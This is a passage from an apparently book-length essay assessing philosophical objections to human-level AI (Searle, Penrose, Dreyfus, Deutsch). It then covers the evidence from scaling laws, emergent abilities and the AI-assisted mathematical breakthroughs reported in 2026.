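Kurzweil made a better point by editing one of Searle's sentences. Searle had written that a computer only shuffles symbols that mean nothing to it. Kurzweil replaced "computer" with "human brain" and "symbols" with "neurotransmitter concentrations", the levels of chemicals that carry signals between neurons. These mean nothing by themselves either, so the same reasoning would show that people understand nothing. Searle can answer that brain chemistry has a causal power that abstract symbols lack. But he admitted in the review that we have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness, so he can't say what this power is or why an electronic circuit running a program would lack it.

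Some of Kurzweil's other replies are weaker. He called it a contradiction to say that a machine could answer questions convincingly in Chinese without understanding Chinese. That is a contradiction only if understanding is an ability, but Searle used the word to mean an inner state. Kurzweil also said that Searle had assumed his conclusion by supposing that the man doesn't understand because "he is just a computer". Searle answered, fairly, that the man doesn't understand because he never learned Chinese.

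Kurzweil also argued that machines need not manipulate symbols, since neural networks organise themselves. Searle had already replied in his review that, by the Church–Turing thesis, a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. He was right about the networks that companies use now, which run on digital chips as arithmetic that a person could do by hand with enough time and paper.

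He would need a great deal of patience. Kurzweil objected that the man would spend millions of years on a conversation, and the figures bear him out. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a man who did one operation per second would need

10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 32 million years

to reproduce one second of a brain's work. GPT-3 is much less demanding. It uses about two operations for each of its 175 billion connection strengths to produce a word or part of a word, which would take him about 11,000 years.

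Kurzweil thinks the Chinese Room persuades people because they picture a man with a few slips of paper. To show this, he imagined a mechanical typewriter with its linkages altered so that typing a question in Chinese prints the answer. The typewriter could do this only if its linkages were as complicated as a brain, and then it would no longer be obvious that nothing in the room understood Chinese. Searle replied that he had never supposed a man could really carry out all the steps. His point was that even billions of symbol manipulations don't amount to meaning. But his only support for this is our intuition about the room, and intuitions about typewriters and rule books are a poor guide to a process that would take a person 32 million years. Kurzweil grants that complexity alone doesn't necessarily produce consciousness, so he doesn't claim that his reply settles the matter.

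### What Searle conceded

Searle accepted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's claims about what computers would be able to do. He distinguished two senses of "intelligence". In one sense it requires a mental life, so a dog may have some intelligence but a pocket calculator has none. In the other sense we call a machine intelligent because it gets results useful to us. Searle thought it "perfectly legitimate" to say that a chess computer is more intelligent than Kasparov in this second sense.

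All five steps of Kurzweil's argument need only the second sense. If a machine designs a better chip, engineers can build it whether or not the machine understood what it was doing. The pizza comparison is misleading here. Digestion has a physical product, which a simulation doesn't supply, but a simulated calculator gives real answers because its product is information. Proofs, plans and chip designs are also information, and they would work just as well even if, as Searle would say, they mean something only to us.

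Searle's argument matters much more for Kurzweil's hope that people will transfer their minds to computers. If Searle is right, someone who did this and discarded their body would leave behind a program that talked like them but experienced nothing. Kurzweil replied that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation", rather than a mere simulation or an exact copy, and that a well-designed artificial stomach really would digest pizza. Searle thought the phrase hid the problem, because his calculator is functionally equivalent to him, or better, at producing answers to sums, but it doesn't produce the conscious thoughts he has while doing them.

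Kurzweil does not think any measurement could settle whether a machine is conscious. In letters to Searle, he discussed the same question about snails. If biologists found a feature of the nervous system, x, that is present exactly when people are conscious, then finding x in snails would be a reason to think they are conscious too. But human consciousness might also require some further quality, y, that snails lack, and snails cannot tell us whether they are conscious. If that is correct, Searle had no grounds for saying that a conscious computer was "out of the question", and Kurzweil could never show that an uploaded person had survived. Moravec (1999), in *Letter from Hans Moravec*, saw the dispute as a clash between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and newer sciences of mind. Neither side has found an experiment that would change the other's view.

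### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books published in 1989 and 1994, made an argument that does imply a limit on performance. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them, all stated so exactly that a computer could check every step. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, an arithmetical statement G with this property:

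G is true if and only if F contains no proof of G.

Suppose that F proves only true statements. If F proved G, then G would be false, and F would have proved a false statement. So F does not prove G, which makes G true. Gödel needed only the weaker assumption that F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

Lucas and Penrose concluded from this that the mind is not a program. Their reasoning, slightly simplified, is this.

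1. Suppose that some program can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can. The theorems it can prove form a system, F.
2. If F is consistent, it contains no proof of its own statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the program can't, which contradicts the supposition. No program matches the mathematician.

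Kurzweil answers an argument of this type in his 2005 book without naming either man. He starts from Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that some well-defined problems have answers that no general procedure can always find. Kurzweil says people cannot solve these problems in general either, but they make educated guesses and use methods that sometimes work, and a machine can do both.

Kurzweil's example is the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer with a fixed number of internal states, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The problem is to find the most 1s that a machine with n states can write if it eventually stops. Radó proved that no program can find the answer for every n. Kurzweil gives the answer for six states as 35 and says that a computer helped to find the answer for ten. He takes this as a sign that machines will be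 better than people at unsolvable problems. His figures don't fit the standard definition. The answer for five states is 4,098, which a group of volunteers proved only in 2024, using a program to check their proof. The answer for six is larger than a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below. The example supports Kurzweil's claim that people have no general method, but not his claim that computers had overtaken people at such problems.

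His reply also misses part of the argument. Lucas claimed only that, for each particular program, people can see one truth that it can't prove, not that they can solve every problem of some unsolvable kind. The weak point is the third premise, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam noticed in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. The mathematician can prove that G is true if F is consistent, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, but that doesn't mean the mathematician can prove it. She may have good reasons to trust a short list of textbook axioms, but a program that matched her own mind might consist of billions of numbers, and she couldn't tell by looking through them that they would never lead to a contradiction.

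People also make mistakes. Turing pointed out in 1947 that such theorems don't limit a machine that isn't required to be infallible. Penrose took account of errors and in 1994 drew a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm they could know to be sound. He then argued that they were unlikely to rely on one whose soundness they couldn't know, because he saw no reason for natural selection to produce one. But a trained neural network is an algorithm of that type. It makes errors, and nobody can tell from its connection strengths whether its conclusions will always be true. Even if Penrose's 1994 conclusion is correct, a network could still do everything mathematicians do.

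Penrose also needed to explain how a brain could do what no program can. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the answer lies in quantum effects in microtubules, fine tubes inside neurons. Kurzweil quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's objection that the brain is a "hot, wet place", where delicate quantum states would be hard to maintain. Kurzweil adds that if brains did use quantum computing, engineers could copy it, and that even a millionfold increase in the complexity of each neuron would delay brain-level hardware by only seventeen years, or about twice that at the measured rate. He is treating microtubules as a source of more computation, but Penrose needs a physical process that no computer can simulate. Quantum computing does not qualify, because an ordinary computer can, given enough time, compute anything that a quantum computer can. Penrose hopes that a future theory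 joining quantum mechanics with gravity will describe such a process, but no experiment has found one.

### Why machine-found theorems do not settle it

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, but these results do not by themselves refute Lucas and Penrose. When a program such as Lean checks a proof, it confirms that the theorem follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules. A program that listed all possible proofs in order of length would eventually reach any such theorem, though it might take impractically long. Lucas and Penrose never denied this. Their arguments concern truths that a given system cannot prove, and proving theorems inside the system, however impressive, does not show that a program can reach everything a mathematician can.

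A machine can reach some of the truths that are unprovable in F the same way a person can. If it adopts the consistency of F as a new axiom, it can prove G. The enlarged system has its own unprovable statement, so the machine must add another axiom, and so on. A mathematician who tries to stay ahead must also keep adding axioms and judge whether each one is safe. Nobody has found a stage at which people can make that judgement and machines can't.

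The results do count against another of Penrose's beliefs, that ordinary mathematical understanding, and not only puzzles about Gödel's theorem, involves an insight no program could have. If so, programs should have struggled with research mathematics, where understanding matters most. Someone can still say that mathematicians have this insight, but it has become hard to name a piece of mathematics that required it.

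### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that intelligence can't be written down as rules. In his view, people act sensibly because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practical know-how, most of which they could never put into words. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he made a related criticism of the expectation of a Singularity. The fallacy, which the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had described decades earlier, is to get a program to do something simple, assume that it lies on a continuum with human intelligence, and then count every improvement as progress towards human intelligence. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, who compared this with claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

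The argument has two premises. The first is that a project's early successes are evidence of eventual success only if the early tasks lie on a path to its goal. The second is that nobody has shown that the early tasks of AI lie on a path to human intelligence. The conclusion is that AI's early successes give no reason to expect human-level AI.

The reasoning is sound, and it applies to anyone who predicts human-level machines by extending a graph of test scores. But it counts only against this way of forecasting. An approach may still succeed even if its supporters commit the fallacy, so Dreyfus needs his earlier claims about bodies and know-how to show that machines will fail. Those claims do imply a limit on performance, at least for programs without bodies.

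In 1960 Bar-Hillel considered a story in which a child finds a toy box and "the box was in the pen". Translating the sentence requires knowing that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and he thought no program could ever manage this. Language models now translate such sentences routinely. They weren't built by extending the rule-based programs that Dreyfus criticised, so he was right that those programs were not a route to human intelligence. But he also thought that machines would need something like a human body and human needs to acquire common sense, and programs trained on text have acquired a good deal of it without either. Their abilities now go beyond first steps, and each obstacle they pass makes it harder to maintain that no program can match human intelligence.

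### Denton and the organism as a whole

The biologist Michael Denton based his objection on how living things are organised. In the passages Kurzweil quotes, Denton describes organisms as wholes whose parts depend on one another so thoroughly that they exist only within the whole. Engineers build machines from separately designed modules. Denton concludes that organisms and machines are different categories of being, and that no machine can have the powers that come from being such a whole.

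Kurzweil replies that organisms do have distinguishable parts and that some machines aren't modular. His example is the genetic algorithm, a program that generates many variants of a design, keeps the best, combines them and repeats. It makes small changes throughout a design at once, and Kurzweil says the resulting designs lack obvious order in just the way Denton says proteins do. Neural networks are now a stronger example. Training adjusts the strengths of all their connections together, and researchers find it very hard to say what any one connection is for, so Denton's argument fails for the machines that matter most.

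Denton also pointed out that nobody could compute how even a protein of 100 components would fold. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to solve the problem by simulating the forces between atoms, and Denton himself told him that a solution might be a decade away. AlphaFold 2 solved it about fifteen years later by learning from examples. Denton may still be right that no machine grows, heals and reproduces as an animal does, but he assumes, without showing, that intelligence depends on those abilities.

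The neuroscientist Anthony Bell made a similar objection about computers. Engineers design a computer so that its physical workings don't interfere with its program, but a brain has no such separation. Kurzweil answered that some chips have their task wired into their circuits, with no separate program, and that a programmable computer can do whatever they do. The separation is convenient for engineers and doesn't limit what the machine can compute. Bell also raised the more serious possibility that molecular processes inside each neuron might do useful work. Like the complexity of dendrites, this would only increase the amount of computing needed.

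### Deutsch on creativity

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, agrees that human intelligence is different in kind. But in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued that human-level AI must be possible.

1. By the laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object in as much detail as we like. This is the universality of computation.
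2. The brain is a physical object.
3. Therefore some program can do whatever a brain does.

*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum discussion of the full essay, quotes Deutsch as saying that universality was only a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using quantum theory. Penrose would reject the first premise, since he expects new physics that no computer can emulate. Searle would accept the emulation but deny that it understands anything. As an argument about performance, though, Deutsch's is the strongest in this dispute, because it relies only on physics that has passed every test so far.

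Yet Deutsch also wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress at all in six decades. In his view, people are special because they create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He takes this account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. He argued that until someone understands this process well enough to program it, better chatbots and game players bring human-level AI no closer. He called the problem "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". This unusually strong version of the missing-method objection leaves no role for extra speed and rules out Kurzweil's plan to find the method by scanning brains.

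In a passage quoted in *Creative blocks*, Deutsch argues that ordinary programming won't work because nobody can specify creativity in the way that they can specify what other programs should do. A programmer can define a win at chess before writing any code, but anyone who could define the right new theory in advance would already have it. Machine learning gets around part of this difficulty. In mathematics, a program can check whether a proof is correct, so nobody has to know the proof beforehand. There is no such checker for good explanations in physics or history, so Deutsch's point still applies there.

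Deutsch thought the missing idea might be small, and found it plausible that "just a single idea" stands between us and the breakthrough. People can create explanations and apes can't, he argued, so the information needed must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But Kurzweil would also expect a small genetic difference if the main change was a larger cortex, since a few mutations can be enough to enlarge one, so the DNA comparison doesn't favour a new idea over a larger cortex. The comparison also limits only what evolution had to add to an ape's brain, and nobody has a program that can do what an ape's brain does.

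In September 2025 Deutsch accepted a test that would change his mind. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* describes an event in Berlin where Sam Altman of OpenAI, speaking by video link, asked him about a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his explanation that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning prompts into output. Windows Central, a technology news site, objects that a model could solve this one problem and still be poor at many others. That matters less to Deutsch because he thinks the ability to create explanations makes an intelligence general.

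By agreeing to the test, Deutsch accepted that a machine could refute his objection by passing it. Physicists could judge the theory fairly easily by checking it against experiments. The machine's account of how it reached the theory would be harder to judge, because a language model can give plausible reasons for its work whether or not they guided it.

The mathematical results of 2026 challenge Deutsch's argument more than Lucas's or Penrose's. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch says that people create mathematical knowledge the same way as any other, by conjecture. If so, a machine that finds a deep new proof seems to have done some of what he calls creative. He could answer that people chose most of the problems, and that a system which works on whatever it is given has not shown the part of creativity he cares about. That distinction is reasonable, but it is narrower than his claim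 that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI at all, which Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* lists in its summary of an earlier talk.

The sociologist Harry Collins drew the line between mathematics and science instead, shortly after OpenAI reported in September 2026 that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, such as a game with fixed rules or a set of clean data, including discoveries that people lack the endurance to make. Frontier science, he argues, also requires deciding what counts as data, and scientists do this by inventing new language together as they meet unforeseen problems. He concludes that an AI that takes no part in such a community can never make a genuine scientific discovery. His example is BACON,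 a 1980s program credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion, although it had started from data that already fitted them. Collins's argument does predict a limit on performance, but only for a machine that stays outside the community. He gives no reason why a program couldn't join one by helping to run experiments and arguing with the scientists about what the results mean.

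## What more computing did for learning machines

The threshold reply holds that enough added quantity changes quality. The growth of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the nearest thing to an experiment on this claim, because engineers can enlarge a network without changing its design. If the claim is right, larger networks with more training should start doing things that smaller ones can't.

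In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that the history of AI favoured quantity. He concluded from seventy years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first and then stopped helping, while computing kept getting cheaper, which benefited programs that could use more of it.

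Like Kurzweil, Sutton relied on the falling price of computing, but he drew a different lesson about software. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and told researchers to stop building them into programs. Allen and Greaves made a similar point about the brain and concluded that human-level software was far off, while Sutton concluded that a learning program should capture the complexity so that nobody has to understand it. Sutton's argument also counts against Kurzweil's plan to model the brain region by region, though Kurzweil could answer that he wanted to model how the brain learns and not only what it has learned.

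Sutton chose his examples from fields where using more computing had worked best. Lanier's example, evolved programs, would have fitted Sutton's lesson less well, because they did not transform software despite a decade of faster computers. Sutton also wrote that the extra computing proved effective once "a means was found to put it to good use". Even the vision networks he praised use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. His essay is good evidence about which methods succeed in the long run, but it doesn't show that more computing is enough without them.

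### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured formula that links a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured several for networks that predict text. Such a network reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its error, or loss, is

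L = average of −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in twenty gives 3.0.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable connection strengths, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. With plenty of data and a well-chosen model size, the loss followed

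L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is the computing used in training and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. At the price trend Epoch AI measured for AI chips, a fixed budget would need 34 years to buy that increase.

However, a small cut in loss can reduce a network's uncertainty considerably. A network with a loss of 3.0 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^3.0, or about 20, equally likely tokens. Cutting the loss by 11% reduces that number to 14 or 15. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models needed less text to reach the same loss, so added size improved their learning as well as their predictions.

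The arrangement of the network mattered surprisingly little. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters. This gives defenders of the threshold reply strong evidence that amount can matter more than design. But every network on that curve was a transformer. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. These did about as well as transformers near the start of a passage, but soon stopped benefiting from more preceding text. A scaling law describes one method, and a different method can have a worse curve.

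Two years later, researchers at DeepMind changed the recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to their own training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because the next word can't always be predicted. A/N^α is the penalty for a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

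Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. For each token, every parameter requires about two operations to make a prediction and four to correct the error. With a fixed amount of computing, a larger network must therefore train on fewer tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the loss formula, limited size added 0.05 to its loss and limited data added 0.25, bringing its predicted loss to 1.99. Its successor, Chinchilla, used roughly the same amount of computing but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss was 1.94, and it did better than Gopher on most tests.

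Substituting D = C/6N into the formula and minimizing the loss shows that N should grow as C to the power β/(α + β). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α and β come out nearly equal, which makes the power about one half. With a hundred times the computing, the network should then be ten times larger and train on ten times the text. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a network 29 times larger with only about three and a half times the text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new recipe, with no added computing, helped as much as having between 1.75 and 4 times as much computing.

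Researchers in 2026 treat these formulas with more caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a "local empirical model", because the slope can differ from one range to another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the Chinchilla formula to predict the loss of large runs from small ones, and found that its errors grew with the gap in computing between them. This makes it harder to forecast human-level AI by extending the curve, as Kurzweil did with chip prices. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show what a model with that loss can do.

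### Reinforcement and longer reasoning

The data penalty, B/D^β, shrinks only with more text, and adding chips doesn't increase the supply of good human writing. Developers have since found two other uses for computing. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens the connections that made the successful ones more likely. This works best when a program can reliably check the results, as with sums that have known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model produces its own practice material, so human text matters less.

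The second is longer reasoning at the time of use. A model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, tries several approaches and drops the ones that fail. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, combined both. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a competition for strong American school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%. The rise from 12% to 74% came from both a new training method and more computing, but the rise from 74% to 83% came from running the same network more times.

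Extra attempts help most when a program can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a network has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time, and five hundred will do so more than 99% of the time. A faster computer can therefore make a rare success reliable, but only if that chance is above zero. A critic who thinks machines lack a necessary method can argue that it is still zero for the hardest parts of human thought. Reinforcement learning makes this argument harder to defend, because it trains the network on its rare successes and so raises its chance of success in the next round.

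The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* puts models that combine these methods in a separate class, large reasoning models. A scaling law for text prediction covers only the first stage of their training, so by 2026 "more scale" could mean more text, a larger network, more practice or a longer attempt at each problem.

### Whether the jumps are real

The scaling laws show that error falls smoothly, but if the threshold reply is right, abilities should sometimes appear abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose steeply.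 Their designers had not programmed the larger versions to add, but had only made them bigger and trained them to predict text.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps were a mirage. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they argued that the jumps come from the choice of measurement, not from the models. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the scorer gives a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.80 solves the whole problem 0.80¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. At 0.90 that becomes 35%, and at 0.95, 60%. The effect is stronger for longer problems.

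| Success at each step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

The table assumes that the steps fail independently and that the model never corrects a mistake. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, most of the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

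They were right that a sudden rise in a score does not prove a sudden change in the network. But all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to score. One false step in a hundred invalidates a proof, and a program that crashes on its last line may be useless. The last column of the table shows that a network whose accuracy per step improves gradually from 0.95 to 0.999 goes from almost never finishing a hundred-step problem to nearly always finishing it. For anyone who needs the problem solved, the machine has become able to do the job. Defenders of the threshold reply can cite this kind of jump, even though the network itself changed gradually.

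Some jumps also remain when answers get partial credit, as Wei and colleagues found on three BIG-Bench tasks in which models write out an answer. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued that some smooth measures show steady progress before models get any better at choosing answers. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. On a four-option test whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always gives 0.5 to each of the first two options has an average Brier score of 1.0, and a model that always gives 0.25 to all four has 0.75. The second score is better, although neither model has used the question and both are right a quarter of the time.

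Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level. They proposed calling an ability emergent if it appears only below some level of loss. Such abilities can fit with smooth scaling laws because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If one token in ten thousand depends on doing a sum, and a network learns to add so that its probability for the right digit rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its average loss falls by only (ln 9)/10,000, or about 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a graph.

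Another explanation is that scale brought only one new skill and the rest follow from it. According to a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Lu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the supposed emergent abilities result from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the network's parameters. This explanation makes the list of new abilities much shorter, but it still leaves one that grew with scale, because small models are poor at in-context learning too.

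Researchers have observed part of in-context learning emerge during training. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small mechanisms inside a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict whatever followed it then. After "Ada Lovelace" appears once in a text, a network with an induction head will predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. The mechanism forms within a short stretch of training, when in-context learning improves sharply. A transformer needs at least two layers to form it, however long it trains. This is the clearest known case of added quantity producing something different in kind, since the second layer is the same sort of component as the first, but the two together run an algorithm that one can't. That algorithm is very simple, though, and it doesn't follow that a thousand more layers would produce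 every algorithm a person uses.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2022, it was surprising that a large network could add. Fortune (2026) dates the rapid improvement in models' mathematical ability to mid-2025, when they first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2026, a model from Anthropic resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

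On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November, also with a great deal of help from AI. Their result does not require an outside force.

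The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). It places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted every step.

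One famous proof might owe a lot to luck or to a gifted human partner, so a count across many problems is better evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. People resolved some of the 32 with heavy help from AI.

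djbinder found no sign that the machines did well just by trying cases faster than people can. A fast search may find a counterexample, which is enough to disprove a general claim, whereas a proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 78 of 372, in a set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The comparison is limited, because a good counterexample can take as much insight as a proof and a program can search for proofs too, but it does rule out the simplest explanation, that the machines only search through examples.

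The October results are also harder to explain by brute force than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them, with full solutions to 63% and special cases of another 27%. By Leech and colleagues' rough estimate, the computing for each cost between $100 and $1,000, which is less than a mathematician earns in a week. One of the release's best results, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, took much more computing than the rest.

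Whether the machines had new ideas depends partly on what counts as a new idea. The same analysis describes the zeta-function paper's contribution as a way to make two existing methods work together. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls the solutions "deeply creative". As Sauer says himself, a large part of human mathematicians' work is reusing known tricks where nobody had thought to try them. A critic who calls this mere recombination would need to show that people do something else often enough to explain their success.

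### The medallists' reply

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new insight that others could study, simplify and eventually teach. Machines that produce true-or-false answers in bulk could break this link between solving problems and understanding them.

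The Riemann proof, which came two months later, is a good example of what worried them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that the computer checks do not explain the argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting the ideas would take years. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accept, already fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

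The declaration gives the qualitative-gap objection less support than it appears to. Its signatories were worried about the future of human mathematics, and when they wrote that "AI-conceived ideas" need willing mathematicians to develop them, they conceded that machines can have ideas. A critic can still use their distinction to argue that machines have acquired the proxy without the understanding. If understanding means an inner state, this is Searle's position again, and no theorem could refute it. If it means the ability to simplify a proof, explain it and see which questions it raises, the claim can be tested. A machine that turned the 17 million lines into a proof that graduate students could follow would pass a large part of that test.

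### Why the experiment has no control

These results support the threshold reply in a limited form. When engineers kept the method fixed but made the networks larger and trained them more, the networks gained some abilities that nobody had designed, and gradual improvement at each step of a task let them complete long tasks that had been hopeless before. Pinker's remark that processing power is not pixie dust is still true of a pocket calculator, but it does not fit these networks well, because their training method turns processing power into skill.

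The mathematical results can't show how much of the change came from quantity, because almost everything changed at once. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. One per cent of the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 could perform about 450 times as many in ninety days. By Kaplan's formula, that increase alone would cut the loss by about 26%, but no formula predicts from that reduction whether a model can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Developers also changed the balance of size and data, added reinforcement learning, let models reason at length and connected them to proof checkers. People contributed as well. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he started the search in a simpler setting and steered it to another in which two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial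 suggestion late on.

Computing and method are also hard to separate in principle. Reinforcement learning on long proofs would have been hopeless with the computers of 2000, and researchers find out which methods work by running many expensive trials. A defender of the missing-method version can say that the systems of 2020 lacked methods that people then had to discover, while a defender of the threshold reply can say that these methods were few and general, as Sutton predicted, and that most of the improvement came from scale. To decide between them, a company would have to train GPT-3's design with GPT-3's training methods and the computing of 2026, then see whether the result could do research mathematics. The run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and probably produce a worse model than the company already has, so nobody has much reason to try it.

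## How much of the progress needed new methods

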